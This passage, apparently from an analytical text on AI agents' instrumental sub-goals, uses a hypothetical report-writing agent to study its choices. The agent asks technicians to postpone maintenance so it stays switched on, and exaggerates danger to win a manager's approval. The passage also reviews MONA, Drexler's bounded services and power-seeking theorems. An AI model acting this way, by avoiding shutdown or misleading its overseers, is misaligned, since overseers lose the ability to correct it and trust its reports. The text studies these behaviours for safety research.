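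The main difficulty is choosing the baseline against which to measure change. Suppose the agent in C loses 0.2 if the state of the maintenance at five o'clock differs from the baseline, and suppose the technicians will certainly come that afternoon unless they agree to a postponement. If the baseline is the office as it was when the agent started, the maintenance itself counts as a change. Working directly is then worth 0.475 − 0.2 = 0.275, and asking for a postponement is worth 0.846 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.806, so the penalty gives the agent a further reason to keep the technicians away. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the postponement is the change, and asking is worth 0.846 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.686. This makes asking less attractive, but the penalty would have to exceed about 0.46 to deter it. Measured against inaction, however, the delivered report is also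 a change, as is whatever the client does after reading it. The designer has to exempt the effects she wants, which requires much of the same knowledge about what matters to her that she lacked when she wrote the objective.

### Training an agent on one step at a time

The objectives so far were formulas built into the agent. Developers usually shape an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to them. Training normally reinforces an action even when the reward comes much later. If an agent happened to leave a file open and this delayed the maintenance, more reports would get finished, and training would strengthen the habit even if nobody in the office understood why it worked.

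Farquhar and colleagues, in *MONA* (2025), propose a training method that cuts this link. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method rewards each step as if nothing came after it, which makes it a stricter relative of the time limit in version 4. On its own, this would produce an agent that never does anything in preparation for something else. The method therefore adds a second term:

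reward for a step = r^I + r^A.

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can learn to prepare for later steps, but only when the overseer can see how the preparation helps.

In setting B, asking for access earns no immediate reward because it does not deliver a report. If the manager considers a properly completed request a useful step, she can give it an approval of, say, 0.27, and the agent learns to make such requests. In C, she can give a request to postpone maintenance zero or negative approval because she would rather the maintenance went ahead. The agent then has no reason to learn to make that request, even though it would have led to more finished reports. Leaving the file open also earns nothing, unless she is persuaded that it is good practice. Farquhar and colleagues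 say that an agent trained this way has no reason to learn opaque strategies, since they bring no extra reward or approval and probably have drawbacks.

The agent can still cheat within one step. It could write a request that exaggerates how badly it needs the database, and earn approval for it. *MONA* explicitly accepts this possibility in exchange for reducing *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a sequence of steps leads to high reward in a way the designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues think single-step hacking is easier to deal with. That seems right for the manager, who can read one message and ask whether it is honest, but may not notice the combined effect of twenty harmless-looking messages.

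In the office example, how much performance the agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If she doesn't realise that the missing figures matter, she won't approve of seeking access, and the agent's chance of success in B stays at 0.60 instead of rising to 0.87. An agent trained on final results might have discovered the value of access without her. An agent trained on approval will fail to learn more of the useful steps as the gap between its knowledge and its overseer's grows.

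Drexler gives another reason not to read the formula as the agent's utility function: rewards in reinforcement learning guide training, and the trained agent need not value them. *MONA* changes what the training strengthens, but the modeller still has to check whether the resulting agent cares only about the current step.

### Bounded services

Drexler makes a much larger claim for bounded objectives. He proposes picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services that could eventually cover every task people want done, rather than as a single agent with a goal. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". A service might translate a book, prove a theorem or design a circuit. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that such systems do what someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Some of them, such as self-driving cars, are agents that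 have to plan and make decisions, but in his view their goals are still bounded.

Drexler's argument starts from another thesis of Bostrom's, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. If that is true, a highly intelligent agent can have the goal of translating one sentence. The familiar convergent sub-goals serve goals of indefinite scope and duration. Pursuing long-term power would waste effort on a task that ends soon, and developers who train for efficiency will tend to remove such waste. He compares this to a bus, which will never set a land speed record because its designers optimised it for something else. A translation service also doesn't need the goal of improving itself, since improving it is a separate task for a separate service.

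This holds only partly for the report agent. Its task is bounded in scope and ends at five, so it has no use for next year's computing power. But access to the database and the postponement both help it before five. Staying switched on until five is a modest kind of self-preservation, and the technicians encounter it when they arrive at three. So the bounds make the agent's sub-goals shorter-lived without removing them. Bounds don't necessarily make sub-goals smaller either, as Minsky's chess player illustrates. Drexler deals with that case by requiring the objective to penalize resource use. Unlike the penalty in version 3, this covers acts that nobody thought to list. It would discourage the chess player from taking over every computer in reach, but it would do little in the office, where the manager objects to a short e-mail, which uses few resources.

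Drexler's most frequent example is machine translation, and it supports him better. A translation system takes in one string of characters and puts out another. It may draw on a vast knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives to do this well, but it has no sub-goals in the world because there is nothing for it to do between the input and the output. It can't ask for a better dictionary or more time. This narrowness comes at least as much from the setting as from the objective, and it would disappear if somebody gave the same system an email account and told it to get a book translated by Friday.

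Drexler suggests scoring a system that gives advice by how well things would go *if* its recommendation were followed. Suppose the agent in C doesn't write to the technicians itself but recommends this to the manager. She will accept the plan with probability 0.3 if the agent describes it plainly, and with probability 0.9 if it exaggerates the danger. An agent that values the actual result gets an expected value of 0.3 × 0.846 + 0.7 × 0.475 = 0.586 by being plain and 0.9 × 0.846 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.809 by exaggerating, so it does better to mislead her. Under Drexler's objective it scores 0.846 either way and gains nothing by exaggerating, because the value of a plan once accepted does not depend on how likely she was to accept it. Drexler warns that the market may still favour advisers that people find appealing over advisers that are right.

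### Who joins the services together

The argument so far covers individual services, but large tasks need many of them. Drexler expects these services to work together as specialists do in a firm. In his main example, engineering design, one component talks to the client, another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification, and others propose and test designs, while people choose among the results. Components can compete and criticise one another's work. They need not share a utility function, and a client who distrusts one can consult a competing one. Drexler sees no reason why such a collection should behave like a single maximiser. He also concedes that services could be combined into a fully general agent, that no clear line separates safe arrangements from unsafe ones, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally from coupled services.

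The manager could try this on a small scale by replacing her agent with three services. One finds data in the folders it may read, one writes, and one sends. On a day like B, the first comes back with figures missing. The writing service can't request them from the other department, because it only turns data into text. Somebody or something has to decide whether to estimate the figures or seek access. If the manager decides, she gets the behaviour she wants, but she is interrupted. If she leaves the decision to a coordinating program that is scored on whether a correct report arrives, the program compares 0.87 with 0.60 and seeks access. The coordinating program now has the old agent's decision tree, although every service below it is as narrow as before. The case for bounded services therefore depends on either having people do the coordinating or being able to divide coordination itself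 into bounded tasks.

Richard Ngo questions both assumptions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agrees that AI services may well replace people in most cognitively demanding jobs before anyone builds a single system that surpasses humans at nearly everything. But he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. An overseer service that combines others to perform arbitrary tasks would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer would also be made of bounded services, and says their disagreement would then be about whether such a system can compete.

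Ngo doubts that it can, partly because many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them that drew on conversations, reading and general knowledge, and that changed as he wrote. He can't see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing. He accepts that an advanced system may have parts, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require humans to specify what each part does, or even to understand it, because systems that learn their own internal organisation already tend to do better.

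Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) still expect specialists to win. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that a system with finite resources does better by concentrating them on a few tasks than by spreading them over many. This supports the economic half of the case for services. But they also want systems that learn new tasks quickly. Ngo had said that this ability fits badly into a world of fixed services, because a system that can learn any task is close to being a general agent.

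Language models have provided some evidence for each side since 2019. One general model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, which weakens the argument that broad ability has to be assembled from narrow components. The same model will play an agent with far-reaching plans if prompted to. But developers do adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and they often link several models together. Developers could build the report agent either way from the same model, so the choice between an agent and a set of services is now largely a choice about the surrounding software.

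That choice is under commercial pressure. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another carries it out. The firm then has no reason to keep the executive, and the remaining AI services may become one system with an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

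## Predicting sub-goals when the objective is not known

So far, the manager could fill in her agent's decision tree because she wrote its objective herself. Many people who rely on an agent don't know its objective. They may have bought the agent from a supplier, or trained it without being able to tell exactly what it came to value. They can still list its acts and outcomes and estimate the chances, but they don't know what utilities to assign to the outcomes.

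Some mathematicians and philosophers have tried to make predictions from such a tree anyway. They consider the objectives the agent could have, work out what it would do under each, and check how much the answers agree. If nearly all the objectives make the same act best, the modeller can expect that act without knowing the real objective.

### Counting and averaging

Suppose the technicians ask an agent with an unknown objective to stop. If it stops, the only outcome is that it is off and the office carries on without it. If it continues, it can finish a report, reorganise the archive or write to the firm's clients. The modeller doesn't know how the agent values these four outcomes, so she treats their utilities as independent random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

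She can then work out how likely each choice is to be best. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest utility, so stopping is best with probability 1/4 and continuing with probability 3/4. She can also compare the average utility the agent can get from each choice. A single draw averages 1/2 and the largest of three draws averages 3/4, so the agent does better on average by continuing. The first 3/4 is a share of the possible objectives and the second is a level of utility, and they are equal only because she chose uniform draws.

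Counting the objectives that favour each act can also give a different answer from averaging the gains. Suppose going left gains 1 under one objective in ten, and going right gains 0.05 under each of the other nine. Going left has the higher average gain (0.1 against 0.045), but going right is best under nine of the ten objectives. Counting is the better way to predict what the agent will probably do.

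*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model in which the universe is divided into regions and an agent can use resources gathered in one region to act in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the agent will take actions that add to its resources, even in regions whose condition doesn't matter to it, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

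### Power and permutations

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems that make the counting of options precise. They use a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine how likely each next state is. A reward function R assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. Later rewards count for less, since a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The agent cares almost only about its next state when γ is near 0, and is very patient when γ is near 1. V*_R(s, γ) is the expected discounted total reward for an agent that starts in state s and acts optimally.

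Power, for Turner and colleagues, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging this optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

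The small case fits this model if each of the four outcomes is a state that the agent never leaves, and a waiting state comes between the decision to continue and the choice among the other three outcomes. With independent uniform rewards, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the waiting state has a power of 3/4 at any discount rate, the same as the averages found earlier.

Power and how often an action is optimal both depend on the distribution D over reward functions. If D puts all the reward on the off state, then the off state has the greatest possible power, because an agent that is off receives all the available reward. Turner and colleagues want to be able to say that continuing gives more power, or is more often optimal, without relying on one distribution, so they use *permutations*, which rearrange the same rewards among the states. They say a claim holds for most reward functions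 if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations support the claim as support its opposite. The definition extends to distributions of reward functions in the same way.

Suppose the four final states have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. In six of the 24 possible orders, the off state has the reward of 3, so a perfectly patient agent stops. In the other 18, it continues. Equal rewards produce ties, but no set of four rewards favours stopping in more arrangements than it favours continuing.

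The theorem about options generalises this. Suppose the agent can take act *a* or act *b*, and the futures open after *a* include a copy of those open after *b*, with only the names of the states changed. Suppose also that only these acts lead to the states concerned. Then for most reward functions *a* is optimal at least as often as *b*, at every discount rate. If the agent also can't return to its starting state after *b*, then *a* also tends to give the agent more power than *b* does.

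This condition is hard to meet because the copy has to match step by step. The small case does not meet it, because stopping puts the agent in its final state on the next step, whereas continuing takes it through the waiting state first. With uniform rewards, the probability that continuing is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4. This is 3/4 for a perfectly patient agent, but only 1/2 for one that looks no further than the next step, since the off state and the waiting state are then equally likely to have the higher reward. This result gives some support to Fourie's suggestion of shortening an agent's planning period, even when nobody knows the objective.

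Turner and colleagues' second theorem, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, does cover the small case. Such agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more places to settle, so they tend not to settle in any particular state. They may still pass through that state on the way to another, but an agent that has been switched off can't move on to another state, so it tends to avoid being switched off at all. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

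The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold for agents that learn imperfectly as well. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They write that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will also take it from others. Later theorems by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) and by Krakovna and Kramár (2023) build on the same model.

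### Randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses a more general kind of objective than rewards that add up step by step. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to each complete way the world could turn out, including her own actions. Nobody knows those numbers, so he treats them as random under three conditions. Every world has the same expected value to her. Each world's value is as likely to be a given distance above that expectation as below it. Learning how much she values some worlds gives no information about how much she values the others.

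Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. The same holds for any two complete plans in a longer decision, provided that she can commit herself to a plan. This is consistent with the theorems about options, because the best plan has to beat every alternative. In the small case, Sia is equally likely to prefer stopping or continuing and finishing the report. The same is true when she compares stopping with continuing and reorganising the archive, or with continuing and writing to the clients. But stopping beats all three with a probability of only 1/4. If continuing led to a choice of 999 outcomes, she would still be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but she would continue with probability 0.999.

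Gallow calls an act a convergent means, in a weak sense, if the chance that Sia chooses it from N acts is greater than 1/N. He means nothing more than this by a *bias*, so the bias may be very small and the act may still be very unlikely. He compares it to asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to pick it.

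He finds three biases. One is that Sia tends towards acts that leave less to chance. This comes from averaging, not caution. If an act could lead to several worlds, its expected utility is an average of several random values, and averages tend to lie near the middle. The value of an act that is sure to lead to one world varies more, so that act is more often the best available and also more often the worst. Suppose Sia can choose one outcome for certain or either of two coin tosses, each between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. If her utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution, she picks the certain outcome with probability 0.366 and each coin toss with probability 0.317. Without any bias, each option would have a probability of 1/3.

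Sia also has a bias towards keeping her desires as they are, which matters for whether an objective stays fixed.

Gallow's third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, as in the small case. He shows that it arises if Sia settles on a whole plan at the start, because more of the possible plans begin by continuing. It also arises if she decides at each step, knowing how she will choose later, because she then compares one random value with the best of several.

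None of this amounts to a bias towards survival. Gallow describes a version of Russian roulette in which Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to further choices and the safe option doesn't. In the small case, suppose that stopping leads to a safe retirement, and that continuing carries a one in six chance of destruction before the agent reaches its choice of three. With uniform utilities, the agent continues with probability 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 3/4, or about 0.71, compared with 0.75 without the danger. Destruction is just another randomly valued outcome in this model, and a modeller who assumes that it is bad is assuming something about the agent's desires.

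Gallow makes a similar point about eliminating humanity. Sia might have more choices in a world without people, because nobody would interfere with her. But she might have fewer, because other agents keep forcing new decisions on her. A plan to eliminate them would also leave a lot to chance. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

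His third condition is hard to accept. A report arriving at 4:58 and one arriving at 4:59 are different outcomes, but anyone who learns that an agent values the first highly should expect it to value the second highly too. Agents usually want kinds of things, so similar outcomes should usually have similar utilities. Suppose the three outcomes behind continuing are nearly identical versions of one report. Being able to choose among them then gains the agent almost nothing, and the chance that continuing is best falls from 3/4 to barely more than 1/2. The bias towards leaving less to chance also shrinks, since tossing a coin between two nearly identical outcomes is about as good as having either for certain. Both effects therefore depend more on how different the outcomes are than on how many branches the tree has.

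### Which positions give more power

Tarsney drops the assumption of independence. He uses finite decision trees with at least three final outcomes, and the agent cares only about those outcomes. He calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution with three properties. The distribution is *symmetric*, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely. It is *regular*, so it gives some probability to every region of possible utilities, however small. And it gives probability zero to utility functions that value every outcome equally, because a system with such a function has no goals.

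In the small case, if the distribution over utilities is symmetric and no outcomes tie for best, the agent continues with probability 3/4, whether or not the utilities are independent. If two or three outcomes can tie and the agent then tosses a coin, the probability is still at least 5/8. A symmetric distribution can allow for agents that value everything highly or everything poorly, but not for an agent that probably values the two similar reports alike and the archive differently, because that would treat some outcomes differently from others in advance.

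Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a ranking places one position above another, and an agent with a randomly generated utility function has to choose between them. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

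He thinks of power as the ability to bring about a wide range of *lotteries*, which are assignments of probabilities to the final outcomes. He makes "wide" precise in four ways.

| The first position gives more power than the second if its lotteries | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the second's lotteries, and others | strict |
| contain all of the second's lotteries in their interior | absolute |
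| include a relabelled copy of the second's lotteries, and others | weak |
| contain a relabelled copy of the second's lotteries in their interior | strict |

A lottery is in the interior of a set if the agent could change it slightly in any direction and remain within the set. An agent that gains this freedom can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever it counts as better, so it always prefers the stronger position. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect.

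The third row needs an explanation because extra options may be useless. Suppose going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping X and Y turns the first lottery into the second, so going down gives more power in the third sense. But an agent that prefers X to Y goes up and one that prefers Y to X goes down, and symmetry makes these preferences equally likely. The additional lottery never changes whether the agent goes up or down.

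Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means an ability to pursue one's ends that has no drawbacks, then of course it is useful, but so, he says, are birthday candles with no drawbacks. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the second sense. He also argues that the definitions cover familiar convergent sub-goals such as survival and gathering information. An agent that has been destroyed is left with a single lottery, which a surviving agent could roughly reproduce by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

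In practice, few choices fit these definitions exactly, since most acts close off some possibilities while opening others. A ranking that covered every pair of positions would help, perhaps with a number for how much power each one gives. Tarsney proves that no such ranking can both be weakly convergent and have strict comparisons that are strictly convergent.

The proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 by raising a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. It gets 1/3 by ruling out a bad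 outcome and 1/2 by raising the good one. Either type can make up almost all of a distribution with Tarsney's three properties, so either position can be the one most agents prefer. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the type of agent, which the modeller is assumed not to know.

Absolute power is an exception because no position is better for any agent. In this example, an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty gets an expected utility of 1, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, since small departures from certainty make only a small difference. If the alternative was a position worth 1/2 and disaster was worth 0, the hard-to-please agent would accept any risk of disaster below 1/2 in exchange for absolute power. But the easy-to-please agent would accept no risk if it could already rule out the one outcome it dislikes.

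How much the exception matters therefore depends on how much power agents can realistically get. Tarsney thinks convergence may be very informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be much less informative in a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful agents fall far short of that and trying for more is risky. An agent working in an office has no good chance of near-absolute power. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever topping he asked for, so each has absolute power over the order. One friend's power would come at another's expense only if they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to each other.

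### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad accepts that these results may have some merit but argues that people have concluded too much from them. He distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help many agents, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results. Arguments that AI threatens human existence need this third claim.

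The formal results fit this division fairly well. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is an average measure of how well an agent could do from a position, so it is relevant to Goal Realization. Their theorems about optimal acts come closer to supporting Goal Pursuit, because an optimal act has to be better than the alternatives. None of the theorems settles how far an agent would go, which is the subject of the third claim. Thorstad also points out that power in this sense is compatible with any purpose, including a selfless one. He thinks the theorems are better suited to a different claim, that an agent already set on disempowering people would resist being switched off.

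Thorstad's most striking objection is a thought experiment. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state, which he replaces with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and each state stands for a harmless inner activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem about options then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

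In the small case, twelve interchangeable rest states behind "stop" are more than enough to make stopping more likely to be best. Only three of the fifteen final outcomes now lie behind "continue", so continuing is best with probability 3/15. Thorstad says his opponents can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to remove. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the rest states are all much the same and would value them alike. But then they can't rely on the number of states, which was also the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

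The second answer is more plausible, and it causes as much trouble as Thorstad thinks. A modeller could describe the same office in any of these ways:

| Final outcomes in the model | Behind "stop" | Behind "continue" | Probability that continuing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One off state, three kinds of work | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Twelve rest states, three kinds of work | 12 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Rest or work | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
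| Twelve rest states, a hundred versions of each kind of work | 12 | 300 | 0.96 |

Every row describes the same office, so a defender of the theorems has to say which description is right. The natural answer is to count outcomes separately when an objective could plausibly distinguish between them. People train agents to affect reports, archives and clients, but rarely to prefer one imaginary sheep to another. Counted this way, "continue" leads to a wider range of outcomes, and the tendency to keep going still holds. But this answer depends on a judgement about which objectives agents are likely to have, and the method was supposed to work without such a judgement.

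Thorstad also questions whether permutations of an agent's values are relevant to what that agent does. Suppose an agent assigns 3 to being off and 2, 1 and 0 to the other outcomes. It would continue under 18 of the 24 arrangements of these numbers. The agent nevertheless stops, because it acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad then considers whether the agent was lucky to end up with these values. He says that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that this preference is no accident. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the permutations in which he behaves badly, but hardly makes him more likely to do so. Similarly, a capable agent that has learned from reasonably good training data could hardly have ended up with an arbitrary arrangement of its values.

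The best reply is that the permutations are meant to describe what the modeller doesn't know about the agent, not the agent itself. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They conclude that someone with no prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power when the conditions of the theorems hold. Adding information about training can change that expectation.

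Suppose the modeller is 90 per cent sure that training has produced an agent that stops when asked, and has no idea what the agent values if training failed. In the small case, where three of the four outcomes lie behind continuing, she should expect it to continue with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. With a thousand outcomes behind continuing instead of three, the probability would rise only to about 0.1. Thorstad is therefore right that adding bad options makes little difference once there is good evidence about training. These figures are also too high if failed training usually produces agents that still share most of the intended values, because the calculation treats a failed agent's values as random. Still, most people would consider a one in ten chance of ignoring a request to stop far too high for an agent that could do serious harm, and Tarsney makes a similar remark about a 50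 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power. The modeller still has to judge how strong her evidence about training is.

### When the task is known

The manager knows her agent's objective, and this changes the prediction much more than any of the theorems do. Settings A, B and C have only two final outcomes, a correct report by five o'clock or none. If she knew nothing about the objective, she would have to treat an agent that wants the report to fail as equally likely as one that wants it to arrive. The first would avoid the database in setting B because access makes success more likely. She would therefore give even odds to the agent seeking access in B, and to it seeking a postponement in C. Once she knows that the agent wants the report to arrive, she no longer has to count how many possible objectives favour access. She can predict that the agent will seek it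 because it raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.87.

Knowing the task can also rule out sub-goals that look convergent. Gallow describes an agent that only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources, invent technology or improve its own reasoning, because these would delay the milk. The same is true of the report agent in setting A, where any extra step only wastes time.

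More often, a manager knows the task but not exactly how the agent's objective represents it. She can then base her forecast on a short list of realistic objectives instead of every possible one. She could use the five versions of the report agent's objective compared earlier, counting the two thresholds separately. Suppose she considers all five equally likely, and that an agent picks at random when both plans meet its threshold. The agent then takes the extra step with probability 0.2 in setting A, 0.6 in B and 0.7 in C. These figures are only as accurate as her list and weights, but she can check the predicted differences between settings and see how the forecast changes if one of the five objectives becomes less likely.

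A small unknown part of an objective can also matter when the task no longer determines what the agent does. Suppose the agent values a correct report at 1, and training has also left it with faint preferences about other things, worth between 0 and 0.005 in total. In setting A these can't outweigh the 0.01 difference between the two plans, so the agent works directly, as it would without them. Once the agent knows the report has arrived, the task gives it no reason to prefer one act to another, so the faint preferences determine what it does. If the technicians now ask it to stop and it has three other options, the modeller is back in the small case. If she knows nothing about those preferences, she should expect it to continue with probability 3/4, subject to the doubts about how to divide the outcomes. Watching the agent write reports in setting A would not have shown her these preferences,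 because they didn't affect how it worked.

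## Modelling an agent with limited time, knowledge and computing power

So far, the agent has always found its best plan instantly and without effort. Real agents run out of time, lack information and make mistakes. A modeller can add these limits at several points in the model, and the sub-goals to expect depend a good deal on which point she chooses.

### Deciding when to stop searching

In a 1955 paper, Herbert Simon described a chooser who looks at options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might set a minimum price and accept the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this standard an *aspiration level* and later named this way of choosing *satisficing*. The threshold that the manager wrote into her agent's objective determined which plans were acceptable. Simon's threshold also ends the search, so the agent's choice depends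 partly on the order in which it thinks of plans.

In setting C, working directly is worth 0.475 and seeking a postponement is worth 0.846. With an aspiration level of 0.45, the agent accepts whichever option it thinks of first. If that is working directly, it starts work and never considers writing to the technicians to seek a postponement. With an aspiration level of 0.50, it rejects working directly and keeps looking.

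In Simon's model, the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. An agent that has had months of A days, with a 0.95 chance of success on each, will therefore start its first C day with a high aspiration level. It will reject working directly, which has a 0.475 chance of success, and search for something better. It will settle for working directly only if its aspiration level falls before it thinks of the technicians.

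A more calculating agent compares the likely gain from searching with the time it takes. Suppose the time spent looking for another plan lowers the chance of success by 0.005. In setting A, even a perfect plan would add only 0.05, so the search is worthwhile only if it has a better than 1 in 10 chance of finding one. In C, a 1 in 74 chance of thinking of the postponement is enough. Either way, the agent searches hardest in unfamiliar and difficult settings, where the manager has the least experience of the plans it finds.

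Limited knowledge can add sub-goals as well as remove them. An agent that has never heard of maintenance won't try to postpone it. But suppose the agent knows that technicians come on one afternoon in ten, but not which one. Its risk of an early switch-off on any afternoon is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, well above the 0.013 at which asking them to postpone becomes worthwhile. It therefore asks every day, even though no visit is planned on nine days in ten. This gives it an average 0.931 chance of success, against 0.903 for working directly. An agent that could see the technicians' schedule would ask only on days when a visit was planned, and would succeed slightly more often.

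### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in 1995. The best act may take too long to compute, so they asked which *program* does best, out of all those that a particular machine can run. A program is *bounded optimal* if it solves

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the average utility that the machine achieves with that program in environment E. Time spent computing counts against a program because the world moves on in the meantime.

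Suppose the manager's machine can run three programs, and that A, B and C days are equally common. One program always starts work immediately. Another always begins by sending a standard request for any data access and running time the job might need. The third works out the best plan each day, but the calculation lowers its chance of success by 0.02.

| Program | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
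| Always work directly | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.675 |
| Always send the request first | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.846 | 0.885 |
| Work out the best plan | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.826 | 0.869 |

The program that always asks is bounded optimal, although on A days it asks for things it doesn't need, which a perfect maximiser would never do. A faster machine would remove this behaviour once the penalty for calculating fell below about 0.003, because the planner would then do better. The planner leaves other departments alone on A days and approaches them on the other two types of day.

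The answer also depends on the environment the designer had in mind. If B and C days are equally common but together make up less than about 3 per cent of all days, always working directly beats always asking. A designer choosing between those two would then install a program that never approaches anyone, even on a C day. The program would be narrow because C days were rare when she chose it, and she would have reason to replace it if they became common.

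### Looking only a few steps ahead

Suppose the agent starts at one o'clock, the technicians are due at three, and the agent can look only one hour ahead, so it does not foresee being switched off. By its estimate, working directly has a 0.95 chance of success and asking for a postponement has a 0.94 chance, so it works directly. Its real chance of success is 0.475. If its horizon is lengthened, the agent keeps choosing to work directly until the horizon passes three o'clock. Its estimates then become 0.475 for working directly and 0.846 for asking, so it switches abruptly to asking.

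A short horizon may only delay the request. An agent that plans again every few minutes will see the switch-off coming at two o'clock, and it can write to the technicians then. The horizon prevents the sub-goal only if the agent sees the danger too late to do anything about it.

Planning further ahead requires much more computing power. A planner that chooses between two acts at each step has 2^d paths to compare over d steps. That is 1,024 paths for ten steps and 1,048,576 for twenty, so doubling the computing power adds at most one step. People also seem to plan within a limit on computation. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* describes an experiment in which people chose paths across a display. Those who planned further ahead recalculated less often, as if each person could do only a limited number of computations per step.

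Planners can lengthen an agent's short horizon by giving it more sub-goals, which works much better than brute force. Horizons may therefore not stay as short as a modeller might expect from these figures.

### Splitting a task to make it manageable

If the agent with twenty steps ahead of it picks a state to reach after the first ten, it can plan each half separately and compare 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048 paths instead of more than a million. An agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from this, and could end up with a worse route if the best one doesn't pass through the chosen state. Some sub-goals therefore exist only because the agent's powers are limited, but they still count as sub-goals because they reduce the planning it has to do.

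Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, built a model of this trade-off. Their example is someone walking from work to the post office who goes by way of a familiar café, because the route from there is easier to work out. In the model, a planner loses one point for every step it takes and one for every unit of time it spends searching:

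value of heading for z from s = expected value of (−length of route − search time).

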